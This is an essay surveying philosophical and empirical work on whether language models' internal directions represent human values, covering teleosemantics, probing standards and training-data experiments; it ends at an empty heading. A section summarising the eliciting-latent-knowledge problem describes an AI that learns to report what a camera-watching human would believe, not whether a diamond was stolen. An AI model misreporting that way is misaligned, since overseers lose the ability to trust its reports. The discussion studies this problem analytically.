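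These examples show that error doesn't explain failure by itself, but they don't solve the disjunction problem. The second map example presupposes a solution, since the map is wrong about the side streets only because it is a map of Toronto. Yetman can set the problem aside because the paper is about whether language models have representations at all, and deliberately leaves open what they represent.

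Yetman's conditions exclude some candidates. A printed map carries information about which inks the factory had, but it doesn't represent them, because nobody using it to navigate does anything related to ink. Similarly, a direction in a base model may carry information about the instructions that a later team of annotators received, because those instructions agree with common usage. The model has no behaviour related to that team, though it may well have some after post-training on the team's ratings.

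### Four standards for beliefs

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when an internal state works like a belief, which requires it to represent whether a sentence is true. They propose four standards that a state can meet to varying degrees, and each has a natural counterpart for care.

| Standard | For truth | For care |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is right about settled facts that the model should know. | It is high for plain cases of looking after someone and low for plain neglect. |
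| Coherence | It gives opposite answers for a claim and its negation, and the same answer for two wordings of one claim. | It does the same for "She looked after him", "She didn't look after him" and "She took care of him". |
| Uniformity | It works the same way for cities, numbers and people. | It works the same way for families, hospitals and strangers. |
| Use | The output depends on it as it would on a belief. | Advice and choices depend on it as they would on a judgement about care. |

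Herrmann and Levinstein's earlier work had shown that accuracy is not enough by itself. Azaria and Mitchell had trained probes to detect whether statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" were true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even though they had trained the probes on other negated sentences.

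Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but some properties that correlate with truth are much harder to rule out. Researchers have to test with settled, uncontroversial claims, and the true ones are also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners. Requiring coherence doesn't rule out these properties either, because most Westerners' beliefs are also fairly consistent.

The problem is worse for values than for truth. Annotators agree most readily on clear cases of care and neglect, where what is good for someone, what people approve of and what sounds kind usually coincide. A moral direction in a model trained mostly on English text could also very plausibly represent "approved of by most Westerners", which would be a far-fetched interpretation of a truth direction.

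Of the four standards, use could best distinguish the rival interpretations, if researchers measured the right behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone who is going out in the rain and could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers change the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should recommend the newspaper. A state that represents what is good for people should affect such advice even when nobody in the conversation would notice the difference. Herrmann and Levinstein consider it redundant to require separately that a state can misrepresent, because any state that marks sentences as true can mark the wrong ones. They are right once we know that the state is about truth.

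### What training selected the state to do

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped our ancestors survive. A heart that stops is failing at that function. *Teleosemantics*, which Ruth Millikan and David Papineau developed in the 1980s, applies this idea to representation. A state represents horses if its function is to indicate horses, and it misrepresents when it occurs without a horse present. Wentworth extends the idea to neural networks, though he isn't sure it is the right solution. On his version, an activation represents horses if training optimised it to be high exactly when horses are present, even if it is sometimes high for cows. Researchers would then have to study what training selected for, as well as what the finished network does.

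Papineau's version in *Teleosemantics* is based on how the receiver of a signal responds to it. Some monkeys climb trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another, and look down when they hear a third. The first call means "leopard" because climbing a tree is the appropriate response when a leopard is nearby. In a language model, the later layers respond to a state by changing the probabilities for the next word.

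Training resembles selection, since it adjusts weights to improve the model's output. Sceptics reply that it selects only for predicting words, but Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selects for passing on genes, and humans do that partly by keeping track of what is true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also rejects the sceptics' argument. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that at least some language models have states that refer to the world. According to *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024), one of their reasons is that developers often train models to produce outputs labelled as true, which gives the models a function that involves the world. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes a similar argument about human feedback. If raters reward truthful answers, truth becomes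 a standard of correctness for the model's internal states, even if it wasn't one before.

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, reaches a different conclusion from the same theory. It argues that a pre-trained model's activations represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and annotations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, likewise argues that a model gets its connection with the world from its human raters. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, concludes that models represent a class of appropriate language that their makers have constructed.

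The claim about pre-training seems too strong. A model trained to predict words may do so by representing something else, as the Othello model did with the board. Yetman describes a version of that experiment in which the training games omitted a quarter of the possible game tree. The model still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised sequences. Representing several of the rivals would help a model predict human text. For example, it helps to represent what people call kind when a story's narrator is about to praise an act, and what was good for a patient when the narrator is about to reveal that the patient died.

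The claim about fine-tuning is more convincing. Raters can reward only what they take to be true, so if they share a misconception, they reward it. The rewards therefore always fit what the raters believe, but only mostly fit what is true. This has different consequences for facts and for values. A state about people's beliefs about Paris isn't about Paris. But surveys and annotators' labels record people's beliefs about right and wrong, so if either is the external standard, a state about those beliefs is about the right thing. It is not about the right thing if the standard is what people would endorse on reflection.

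Functions can also be indeterminate. One commenter on the dialogue supposes that none of our ancestors ever saw a cow at night. Evolution then never selected against responding to such cows, so nothing in the past makes the response a malfunction. Similarly, if raters never saw an answer that pleased the user but harmed them, training didn't favour indicating what helps over indicating what pleases. The commenter suggests that the response is a malfunction if it is going to be selected against, perhaps because a friend will point out the cow's horns. For a language model, this would awkwardly mean that a developer could change what a finished model's states represent by changing the plans for the next round of training.

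Another commenter doubts that training gives functions to individual components. A network could recognise objects perfectly with detectors for things like "horse or night cow or submarine", if it had enough of them and combined them well. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the output, but that doesn't require any single direction to correspond to a human concept. A model could therefore be good at judging care without any one direction being about care.

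### Structure and predictions

On a structural account, a map can represent a city because the relations between its points match the relations between places, and people rely on that match to get around. Similarly, the partial match between a model's value directions and Schwartz's circle, a summary of which values people tend to hold together, could be evidence of what the directions represent. If the model relies on the match, its directions would be about what people value, which may differ from what is good for them.

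However, structure alone doesn't settle what a set of representations is about. Yetman describes an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which a GPT model saw 60 examples of colour codes with their names, then had to name colours from another part of the spectrum. The right name was among its top three answers 34% of the time. When Patel and Pavlick systematically rotated the names through the colour space, giving every colour a new name but keeping the relations the same, the figure was 36%. The model could evidently use the structure whichever names came with it. Similarly, the structure of a set of value directions doesn't determine whether the set as a whole concerns people's welfare or their opinions.

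A match can also be a coincidence. One reply to Wentworth and Petersen gives the example of a murder mystery that happens to describe a real murder exactly. The novel isn't about that murder, because nothing made it match. The commenter therefore requires that some process of optimisation caused the match, but allows the match to be loose. A child who believes in Santa Claus is wrong that he exists but right about the red clothes and the presents, so the belief is still about Santa. If the child instead described a venomous desert creature, we would conclude the child meant a scorpion. A loose match works well when the candidates are as different as Santa and a scorpion, but what is good for people and what people approve of have so much in common that a loose match with one is usually a loose match with the other.

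One commenter appeals to predictions instead. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse at night will expect to see a horse when they point a torch at it, and will be wrong. If they expect brown fur or black and white patches with equal probability, then "horse or cow at night" is a fair description of what their state means. The same commenter objects to the appeal to functions because people can be right or wrong about stars and comets, which didn't matter to their ancestors' survival.

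This seems to me the most useful proposal for experiments, because researchers can measure a language model's predictions directly. In the example of the swindler and the widow, if the direction represents what is good for her, raising its score should make the model predict that she keeps her house. If it represents approval, the model should predict that the neighbours praise him. If it represents only kind-sounding language, the model should predict that he speaks gently next, but its prediction about the money should not change.

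### The pointers problem

What is good for people may itself be ambiguous, between what actually happens to them and what they think has happened. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth models a person as someone who wants a quantity $u(X)$ to be as high as possible. $X$ stands for things that the person can't observe directly and has to infer, such as whether a friend is happy. All the person can act on is an estimate:

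$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)\mid \text{what the person has observed}]$$

But the person cares about $u(X)$ itself. Someone may hope that a friend who went missing ten years ago is living happily, and a comforting lie wouldn't fulfil that hope.

This makes values hard to learn from people's choices, since choices depend only on the estimate. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks a world lower if the pictures include mass graves, but can't account for killings the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that people want atrocities kept out of the news.

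The AI also cannot look up the true state of $X$, because $X$ belongs to the person's understanding of the world and may correspond to nothing in reality. For example, some people care whether ghosts are happy. The *pointers problem* is to find out which things in the world, or in another mind's model of it, correspond to the things a person cares about, and what "correspond" means here. A direction for happiness in a language model might correspond to being happy, to seeming happy, or to whatever writers describe with the word.

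Wentworth is more hopeful about part of this problem in *Alignment By Default* (2020). Networks trained to predict often develop a simple internal representation of trees without being explicitly trained to represent them. He explains this with *natural abstractions*, concepts that summarise the information about a thing that is relevant far away from it. The fact that something is a tree makes a predictable difference at a distance, but the exact positions of its molecules do not. Any predictive system with limited capacity would therefore benefit from the concept of a tree.

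Wentworth gave a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would represent human values simply. Developers could then train such a system further on data about what people want. This data would be only an imperfect proxy for human values, but the system might fit it most easily by using the representation of values it already had. For this to work, the data must be good enough to pick out that representation, but too noisy for the system to learn exactly how people produced the data. He gave this second step a 10% to 20% chance of working, and the whole path about 10%.

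In the comments, he narrowed the claim. He is fairly confident that the *inputs* to human values, the things we care about such as trees, cars and people, are natural abstractions. He is much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. A model could therefore have an excellent concept of a grandmother without any simple representation of how much people value her. Another commenter distinguishes two meanings of "human values". One is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, which nobody could recognise from ten examples. The other is what people mean when they use the phrase. A model can easily learn the second from text, but the commenter calls it a contradictory mess and wouldn't want to live with an AI that maximised human values in the sense used in the average YouTube video.

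### What is so and what a human would think

Similarly, a probe trained on annotators' labels may find a representation of care or a representation of what annotators will say. The Alignment Research Center described the general problem in its 2021 report on *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting an AI to report what it knows. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and people check on the diamond through a camera. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera.

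The developers train the AI to answer questions about the vault, using cases where they are sure of the answer. The AI might learn to report whether the diamond is there, or it might learn to predict what a person watching the camera would believe and report that. As long as the people are right in all the training cases, both methods give correct answers. Their answers differ only when the camera misleads people, which is when the answer matters most.

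Suppose we are looking for a model's representation of care. One direction in its activations might represent whether the person in a text is better off, and another whether an annotator would think so. Labels that are always correct can't distinguish the two. If the annotators make predictable mistakes, their labels match the second direction better, and adding more labels of the same kind increases its advantage.

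### Texts that separate the rivals

To tell the four candidates apart, an experimenter needs texts on which they differ. Each text in the table below separates one candidate from the other three. The annotators come from outside the communities described and follow instructions to count an act as caring only if the text identifies who receives the care.

| Text | Good for the recipient | Community approves | Annotators mark it as caring | Sounds kind |
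|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Get in the car. You're seeing a doctor," she tells her brother. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A doting grandfather gives a two-month-old baby a spoonful of honey. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A mother tenderly feeds her newborn her first milk, which her village considers dirty. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| She leaves warm soup on the church step for whoever is hungry. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

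Honey can carry spores that make babies dangerously ill, but this example assumes that neither the family nor the annotators know this. With a few hundred texts of each kind, a direction that represents what is good for people should score low only on texts like the one about honey, while a direction that represents annotators' judgements should score low only on texts like the one about soup. A mixed direction would score somewhat lower on several kinds. This is a realistic possibility, because Cho and colleagues often found morality mixed with grammar.

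The honey texts are a useful test only if the model has learned that honey is dangerous for babies. Otherwise, a state that is about the baby's welfare would also be high, because the model would wrongly treat the honey as safe. The researcher should therefore ask the model separately whether honey is safe for babies, and keep only examples where it gets such facts right. Medical examples have the advantage that doctors can establish what happened to the baby without consulting anyone's moral opinions, whereas nobody can observe the right answer to a conflict between loyalty and fairness.

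High and low scores show only what the direction correlates with. The next step is to change the direction's score and measure several of the model's predictions at once: whether the baby falls ill, whether the family praises the grandfather, which label an annotator would choose, and how gentle the next sentence is. A direction about welfare should mainly affect the prediction about the baby's health. On theories based on function, what a state represents depends partly on its history, so experiments should also alter the training data. The experiments on moral directions described so far have mostly separated morality from wording, tone and general positivity, but they haven't established whether the directions concern welfare, approval or annotators' judgements.

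### A "value" direction about success

In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) investigated whether Qwen3-8B represents how likely its current approach is to succeed. The name of the direction they found could easily mislead, because *value* here is a term from reinforcement learning, which trains systems through rewards. It means the reward a system can expect from a situation.

One study used 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and the user replies with +1 or −1. In the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule, the researchers subtracted the average activation before the dash from the average after it. For 25 new rules, the resulting direction distinguished words before the rule was satisfied from words after it, with an AUC above 0.95.

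The direction also affects the model's behaviour. When the researchers steered along it on hard mathematics problems, the model went back to correct itself less often and more often said that its answer would be right. When they asked whether the answer was *incorrect*, the same steering made it say "yes" less often, so the effect wasn't a general tendency to agree. The direction does well on tests of information and use, and it generalises across mathematics, code and conversation. But it isn't specifically about what people value, since the hidden rule could equally be to mention a gemstone.

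Qwen's scores on this direction were especially low just before it answered questions such as "is Taiwan China?" and high before it extracted data from a passage. The base model didn't show this pattern. A researcher who saw only those prompts might conclude that the direction represents a preference for harmony over conflict. A similar mistake is possible in studies of human values that compare good replies with bad ones. Post-training may make a model more confident in the kinds of reply that training rewards, so a direction for benevolent replies could partly be a direction for confidence.

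Jiang and colleagues also tested two interpretations of their direction. They trained 50 versions of the model to choose a particular word from a list, such as "grapefruit". When the words appeared in the model's own reply, the share of tests in which the preferred word scored highest rose from 21% to 36.2%. This could mean that the model now represented the word as desirable, or that it was more confident after choosing it. If the word had become desirable, its score should also have risen in the user's list, before the model had chosen anything. In the ten versions they checked, the share for the user's list rose only from 19.3% to 20.2%, which supports the confidence interpretation.

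Jiang and colleagues built a second direction from the same games by comparing paragraphs before and after the first positive feedback. It ranked the preferred word highest more often in both places. When they pushed an option in the user's list along this direction, the model chose that option 44.1% of the time instead of 37.7%. Pushing an option along the value axis didn't make the model choose it more often. They suggest that the second direction represents how good something is, in the sense of being likely to earn the user's approval. These games couldn't have separated being good from earning approval, because the only good outcome in them was a +1 from the user.

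## Would the representation change if human values changed?

If people stopped minding broken promises within a generation, they would write different novels, advice columns and court rulings, and a language model trained on this writing might represent a broken promise differently. If the representation would stay the same, then something other than today's values explains why today's models match them.

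### The path from values to weights

People's values can affect a model's weights in two ways, through the text people write and through the labels and ratings they give.

Factors other than human values also shape the representation. Publishers decide what to print and archivists what to keep. Developers filter the text, choose and instruct the raters, and specify how the model should behave. Most of the text is in English. According to *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, this can skew models towards the values of rich Western societies, perhaps even when the models are multilingual.

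Developers' choices visibly affect models' moral judgments. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave frontier models 116 moral vignettes that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight on care and fairness, relative to loyalty, authority and sanctity, than the Americans did. The models also differed systematically by developer, and each developer's larger models were further from the American baseline than its smaller ones. The public's values can't easily explain the differences between developers, since the developers all draw on much the same public.

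### Changing the case and changing the values

Most experiments change the situation being judged while human values stay the same. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 22 models dilemmas in which they could keep or break a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Variants of the dilemmas spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with the reader's family. Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

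In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, people shifted in the same direction as the models. They shifted most when family was involved (12.2 points) and least when the benefits were spelled out (8.3 points), while most models responded most strongly to the benefits. Models that agreed more with people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily shift more like them. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with people on 45% of the originals, but its shifts in response to vivid suffering had a correlation of −0.12 with theirs. An older Mistral-based model agreed on only 35%, yet its correlation was 0.61. With 20 dilemmas at most, a correlation below about 0.45 could easily be due to chance, so these figures don't reliably show which model is more human-like.

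Sauter and Schirmer also examined the internal representations of one model, Llama-3.1-8B. They derived a direction from each kind of variant, and steering the model along it made the shifts larger or smaller. But the experiment still changed only the case, for example by making the hostages relatives. It didn't change how much people care about relatives.

The difference can be written in terms of interventions. Let $s(x)$ be the score that a model's internal state gives to a case $x$, such as a story about a broken promise. Let $V$ be the values of the people whose writing and ratings went into the training. Changing the case from $x$ to $x'$ measures

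$$\mathbb E[s(x')\mid do(V=v)]-\mathbb E[s(x)\mid do(V=v)]$$

whereas tracking depends on what happens when the values change from $v$ to $v'$:

$$\mathbb E[s(x)\mid do(V=v')]-\mathbb E[s(x)\mid do(V=v)]$$

Here $do(V=v)$ means that an intervention sets people's values to $v$ without directly changing anything else, and $\mathbb E$ averages over chance differences between training runs. For the state to track people's values, the second difference must be in the right direction. If people began to object less to broken promises, the story's score should move towards the scores of acts they accept. A state that only registers whether someone broke a promise would respond strongly when the case changes but not at all when people's values change.

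### Nozick's condition

The philosopher Robert Nozick proposed a similar condition for knowledge in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981). A person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. In a model, the counterpart of a belief is an internal state that marks promise-breaking as something people condemn. The state meets the condition if it would not have marked promise-breaking that way had people not condemned it.

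Nozick added that the method of forming the belief must stay the same. In his example, a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was fine to spare her worry, so she would have believed it anyway. She still knows he is well, because she formed the belief by looking at him, and if she had looked at him when he was ill, she would have noticed.

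A model's training procedure corresponds to the grandmother's method. Suppose the public stopped condemning fraud, and a developer responded by adding training data to keep its model honest. The new model would still represent fraud as wrong, but this would not show that the old procedure failed to track public values, because the developer changed the procedure. A fair comparison changes the values but keeps the same rules for collecting, filtering and training on data.

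### Debunking arguments

A match between a model and people's values may also be a coincidence. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Someone believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief may still be true (one species of baobab grows wild there), but they no longer have any reason to hold it, because the pill would have produced it wherever baobabs grew.

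*Evolutionary debunking arguments* give natural selection the role of the pill. On these arguments, selection shaped our values without tracking moral truth, so we aren't justified in holding those values. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, but the same reasoning applies to models whether or not it succeeds against human morality. If nothing connects a model's state to people's values, a match on the questions tested so far gives no reason to expect a match on the next one.

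It matters how the pill's designer chose the belief, and the same is true of how developers write specifications. If the designer consulted a botanist, and would have written "Madagascar" had the botanist said so, the belief is connected to the facts. Similarly, a developer who consults the public before writing a specification creates another path from the public's values to the model. A developer who writes from private conviction may produce the same document, but any match with the public's values would be largely luck.

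Dale and Saad point out that nobody tries to debunk etiquette this way, because what is polite depends on people's attitudes and would have been different if those attitudes had been different. If the external standard is what people now value, it resembles etiquette. The attitudes that make up the standard also shape the training text, so a match between the standard and the text needn't be a coincidence.

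What people would endorse on reflection is harder to track than what they believe now. Dale and Saad imagine someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong but would drop the belief after fully informed reflection. A model trained on this person's letters could represent the belief perfectly and still be wrong about what they would endorse on reflection.

### What text passes on

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, regard a value such as fairness as a *social object*, which people create and keep changing through the ways they use the idea. For example, a child picks up norms about effort and reward, connects them with the word "fair", and then complains that something is unfair, which adds a little to what fairness means to everyone else. They argue that because much of this history is in text, a model that learns to predict text absorbs it, including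 its contradictions. They conclude that base models already grasp morality "in concept", and that post-training removes the moral systems in them until only the trainers' values are left.

The argument gives a good reason to expect the representation to depend partly on people's values. If centuries of debate about fairness had gone differently, a model trained on the record of that debate would presumably represent fairness differently. Reblitz-Richardson's finding that base models distinguish several moral concerns fits this, since nobody had labelled their training text with moral foundations. But representing a moral concept isn't the same as representing how much anyone cares about it.

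Pock and colleagues accept that the training text may be unrepresentative, and that cultures with strong oral traditions get lost in it. They also think the ideals people write down are a better guide than what people do, since people have committed many horrible acts in the name of good values. That may be sound moral advice, but it is a problem for tracking. If a society praised honesty in writing but promoted liars at work, the model would learn the society's ideals much more reliably than the values it acted on.

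The causal graph shows why a link to text is weaker than a link to values. Let $R$ be the model's representation, $T$ the training text, $L$ the labels and $D$ the developer's choices. If values reach the model only through these, then

$$P(R\mid T,L,D,V)=P(R\mid T,L,D)$$

People's values can affect the model's representation only through the training text, the labels and the developer's choices. The text can also change while values stay the same, for example when a propaganda office publishes ten thousand articles that nobody believes.

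If each effect is roughly proportional to its cause, the effect along a path is the product of the effects of its steps. Suppose that when people's disapproval of broken promises falls by one point, disapproval in print falls by 0.5 points, and that the model's score falls by 0.8 points for each one-point fall in print. The score then falls by only 0.4 points, even though the model follows the text quite closely.

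### Telling the value from what accompanies it

Even when people's choices do express their values, a model may learn something else from them. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests for this by tying a value to a surface feature and then separating the two. For example, a model might read that a user always prefers a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that puts justice first. It must then predict whether the same user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice first. The score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would give 0.50.

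The values came from Schwartz's list and from the moral duties of the philosopher W. D. Ross. For the surface features, Ashkinaze and colleagues picked 20 contrasts that people had rated as shallow, neutral and widely applicable. Nine models averaged 0.30, ranging from 0.23 (GPT-4.1 mini) to 0.40 (Gemini 2.0 Flash). Giving them 40 examples of the user's choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Telling them to go by the underlying value raised the average to 0.33. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. The score was highest when the user's preferred value was tradition (0.51).

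These low scores don't necessarily reflect mistakes, because the user's choices fit a love of formality exactly as well as a dislike of harm. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that following the value isn't always the reasonable prediction. People who knew which value a user preferred predicted the user's choice in 91% of trials, but the models had to infer the value from earlier choices, so the benchmark has no comparable human score. The result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse. Models could match the options to values when told which values were involved, so their difficulty seems to be inferring a value from a pattern of choices.

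The result means that if two users had the same taste in style but opposite values, the models would mostly have predicted the same style of assistant for both. The evidence comes from models no newer than April 2025, which saw the examples in a prompt instead of being trained on them. Training data usually contain exceptions that help separate a value from the traits that usually accompany it, but the benchmark deliberately removed all such exceptions.

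### An invented experiment with broken promises

A more direct test would be to train models from scratch on different texts. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers make two versions of a large collection of stories, letters and advice. Narrators and characters condemn broken promises in the first version but treat them as trivial in the second. In both versions, people make and break the same promises with the same consequences, and everyone still condemns theft and cruelty. The researchers then train several base models on each version.

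They can't compare directions from different models directly, because each training run may arrange its activations differently. Instead, they find a direction within each model that separates acts condemned in both versions from acts accepted in both. They then calculate where promise-breaking falls between the two groups:

$$q=\frac{\bar s_{\text{promise}}-\bar s_{\text{accepted}}}{\bar s_{\text{condemned}}-\bar s_{\text{accepted}}}$$

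Each $\bar s$ is an average score along the direction. Promise-breaking scores like the accepted acts when $q$ is 0 and like the condemned ones when $q$ is 1.

Now add a third society, where people have privately stopped minding broken promises but go on condemning them in print, because admitting the change would cost them friends. Its texts are word for word the same as the first version. The hypotheses predict the following values of $q$, assuming that broken promises do about as much harm as the condemned acts:

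| What the state depends on | People and texts condemn | Neither condemns | Only texts condemn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private values | near 1 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Condemnation in the texts | near 1 | near 0 | near 1 |
| Harm, whatever anyone thinks of it | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

Comparing the first two societies would show whether the state depends on condemnation or only on harm. If $q$ fell from 0.9 to 0.2, for example, the state would depend mostly on what the texts condemn. The second version also contains less disapproval overall, so the researchers should make another version that drops the condemnation of queue-jumping instead. If $q$ for broken promises also fell in that version, the cause would be the general lack of disapproval.

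Training a model for the third society is unnecessary because its texts are identical to the first society's. The same training procedure with the same random numbers would produce the same weights. A model that learns only from these texts can't reflect the private change in values, however large or capable it is.

In reality, private changes in values usually leave traces. People who no longer mind broken promises might write stories that punish promise-breakers less harshly, or rate a chatbot's replies differently in private. If the researchers also post-trained the model on anonymous ratings from the third society, $q$ might fall, depending on how honest the raters were.

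The experiment would test only the last step, from texts to representation, because the researchers change the texts and not anyone's values. A real change in values would also affect how often people broke promises, which promises they made and what happened afterwards, and these effects would change the texts too.

### Training on different opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, ran an experiment of this sort with post-training. They took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups gave different answers, such as 200 questions that divide the political parties. For each pair of groups they built 11 sets of training data, with the share of answers from the first group rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They trained three base models on these sets and measured how often the answers matched each group's majority:

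$$\mathrm{Agr}(p)=\frac{n_1(p)}{n_1(p)+n_2(p)}$$

Here $p$ is the first group's share of the training data, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ count the model's matches with each group.

The models' answers followed the training data but exaggerated its imbalance. On questions whose content was in the training data, a group that supplied 70% of the training answers generally got more than 70% of the matches. This held when Liu and colleagues used the models' full probabilities instead of their top answers. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement with the groups stayed closer to the training mixture.

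The models also moved towards the majority on questions that the training data didn't cover, so they had learned more than a list of answers. This shift was smaller than on the questions the data did cover, and it levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the data. The models' answers depended on the opinions in the data, but they reflected which group was in the majority more accurately than the size of that majority. Liu and colleagues measured answers, not activations, so training may have changed what the models said without much changing their internal representations of the issues.

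Retraining an existing model on new opinions did not always undo the old ones. Liu and colleagues first trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on example answers to give them political leanings of different strengths. A second round of example answers could restore an even balance from any starting point, with mixtures between 40% and 60%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one reply over another, left the original leaning nearly intact when the data were balanced. Some training sequences that included reinforcement learning could not restore the balance with any mixture. If people's values changed, updating an old model might therefore produce a different result from training a new one.

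Raters' preferences may also reveal less about their values than one would expect. *Value Drifts* (2025) found that training on example answers largely sets a model's values, and that training on widely used preference datasets then hardly changes them, because the preferred and rejected replies express similar values. A rater who chooses between two equally honest replies reveals nothing about how much honesty matters to them. Training on synthetic pairs that differed widely in values did change the models' values. How much raters' values affect the weights therefore depends on whether developers have them choose between replies that differ in those values.

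### Predicting value changes from the data

If a model's values depend on its training data, the data alone should be enough to predict how those values will change. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a project from the MATS research programme, attempted this with Olmo-3-7B, whose training data are public, and several other models. The researchers used 43,960 questions, each an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "playfulness & humor" or "trauma responsiveness". Another model rated how strongly each reply favoured either value, and the researchers used these ratings to rank the values.

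Olmo's ranking of values changed most during training on example answers and during preference optimisation. The example answers made Olmo give more weight to safety-related values, and the preference data partly reversed this. Reinforcement learning had little effect on the ranking, probably because its rewards depended only on answers that could be checked, as in mathematics.

To predict the changes, the researchers used replies that expressed each value to represent that value as a direction. They also represented each training example as a direction, such as the difference between the activations for the preferred and rejected replies. They then averaged the examples' projections onto each value's direction to predict how the changes would rank. The predictions generally correlated positively with the actual changes, and using only 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions.

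Text embeddings also predicted the changes well. A separate program produces these lists of numbers to represent a text's content, so they contain nothing about how Olmo represents values. They predicted the effects of example answers better than Olmo's activations did, while the activations were better for preference data. Because a text's general content often predicts the changes too, successful predictions from activations are weak evidence that Olmo's own value directions explain them.

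Activations had a clearer advantage over embeddings on narrow data. Training on buggy code lowered some safety-related values. Embeddings failed to predict these changes because the coding requests looked harmless, but activations predicted them moderately well. The effect of a text may therefore depend partly on how the model already represents it.

All these results are harder to interpret because many of the 265 values rise and fall together with a model's tendency to refuse requests. A method that predicts only a change in refusals could therefore appear to predict dozens of separate values. When the researchers rewrote the questions and sample replies to avoid refusals, the value changes still partly followed the same pattern. They describe their results as somewhat inconclusive. The project is good evidence that training data influence the values a model expresses, but not that the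 model has a separate state for each value that changes with people's commitment to that value.

### Texts from the past

People's values have changed over time, so old texts offer a natural experiment. The simplest approach is to train a modern model further on them. *ProgressGym* (2024) did this with Llama 3 models, using text for each century from the 13th to the 21st. But these models had already learned from modern text, and *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) warns that such models may carry present-day norms into the past. Training only on old text avoids this risk but costs far more.

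*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained from scratch on English text published before 1931, and a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, but trained on text from the web. The pair is the nearest real counterpart to the experiment with broken promises, though their training texts differ in much more than their values. The old text also contains many scanning errors, and some modern material got past the filters, so Talkie has information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

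The conversational version of Talkie has a further modern influence. Levine and colleagues first trained it on old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and similar books, but then used Claude models to judge its replies and to chat with it. The two base models are therefore better for comparing values.

*Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) used the conversational version with 12 morally contested topics adapted from old surveys, such as a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household. Participants tried to predict whether the model would call each thing good, bad or neither, and why. Afterwards, their rating of how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good fell from 5.49 to 4.66 on a seven-point scale. After the same task with GPT-5.5, the rating fell only from 5.54 to 5.39.

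Talkie's answers evidently gave people a less flattering picture of the past than GPT-5.5's did. This is only indirect evidence that Talkie's values differ, because the researchers chose contested topics and selected which of its answers to use. Yakura and colleagues also caution that a model extrapolates from a partial and unevenly preserved written record, so its answers can't establish what people of the period believed.

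Models trained on other languages raise the same problem. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models only on Polish print from before 1918. Given a period phrase about "the Jewish question" in Galicia, the smaller of two models produced the hostile stereotype of the Jewish tavern-keeper. The larger one wrote a birth notice when given a neutral opening. One sample of each kind shows that the models learned the prejudice well enough to reproduce it, but not how widely Poles of the time shared it, because newspaper columns record the views of the people who wrote and published them.

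Levine and colleagues compared Talkie and its twin on knowledge, language and arithmetic, but not on moral directions. Researchers could calculate $q$ in both base models for acts on which opinion has changed since 1930 and for acts on which it has hardly changed. If $q$ differed between the models only for the first group, scanning errors would be unlikely to explain the difference. The test passages would need to avoid mentioning their period, because the modern twin has also learned from history books and may represent what people thought in 1930 as well as what they think now.

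## Do a model's words and actions follow the values it represents?

A model might break its own promises even if its representation of broken promises followed every change in public opinion. People, too, often know what others value without acting on it. A man who has always lived in the same village knows that neighbours visit a bereaved family within the week. He could tell a newcomer exactly who would be offended if they didn't visit, and then not visit himself. Any test of his predictions would show that he knows what the village values, but that knowledge doesn't guide what he does.

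### Belief and desire

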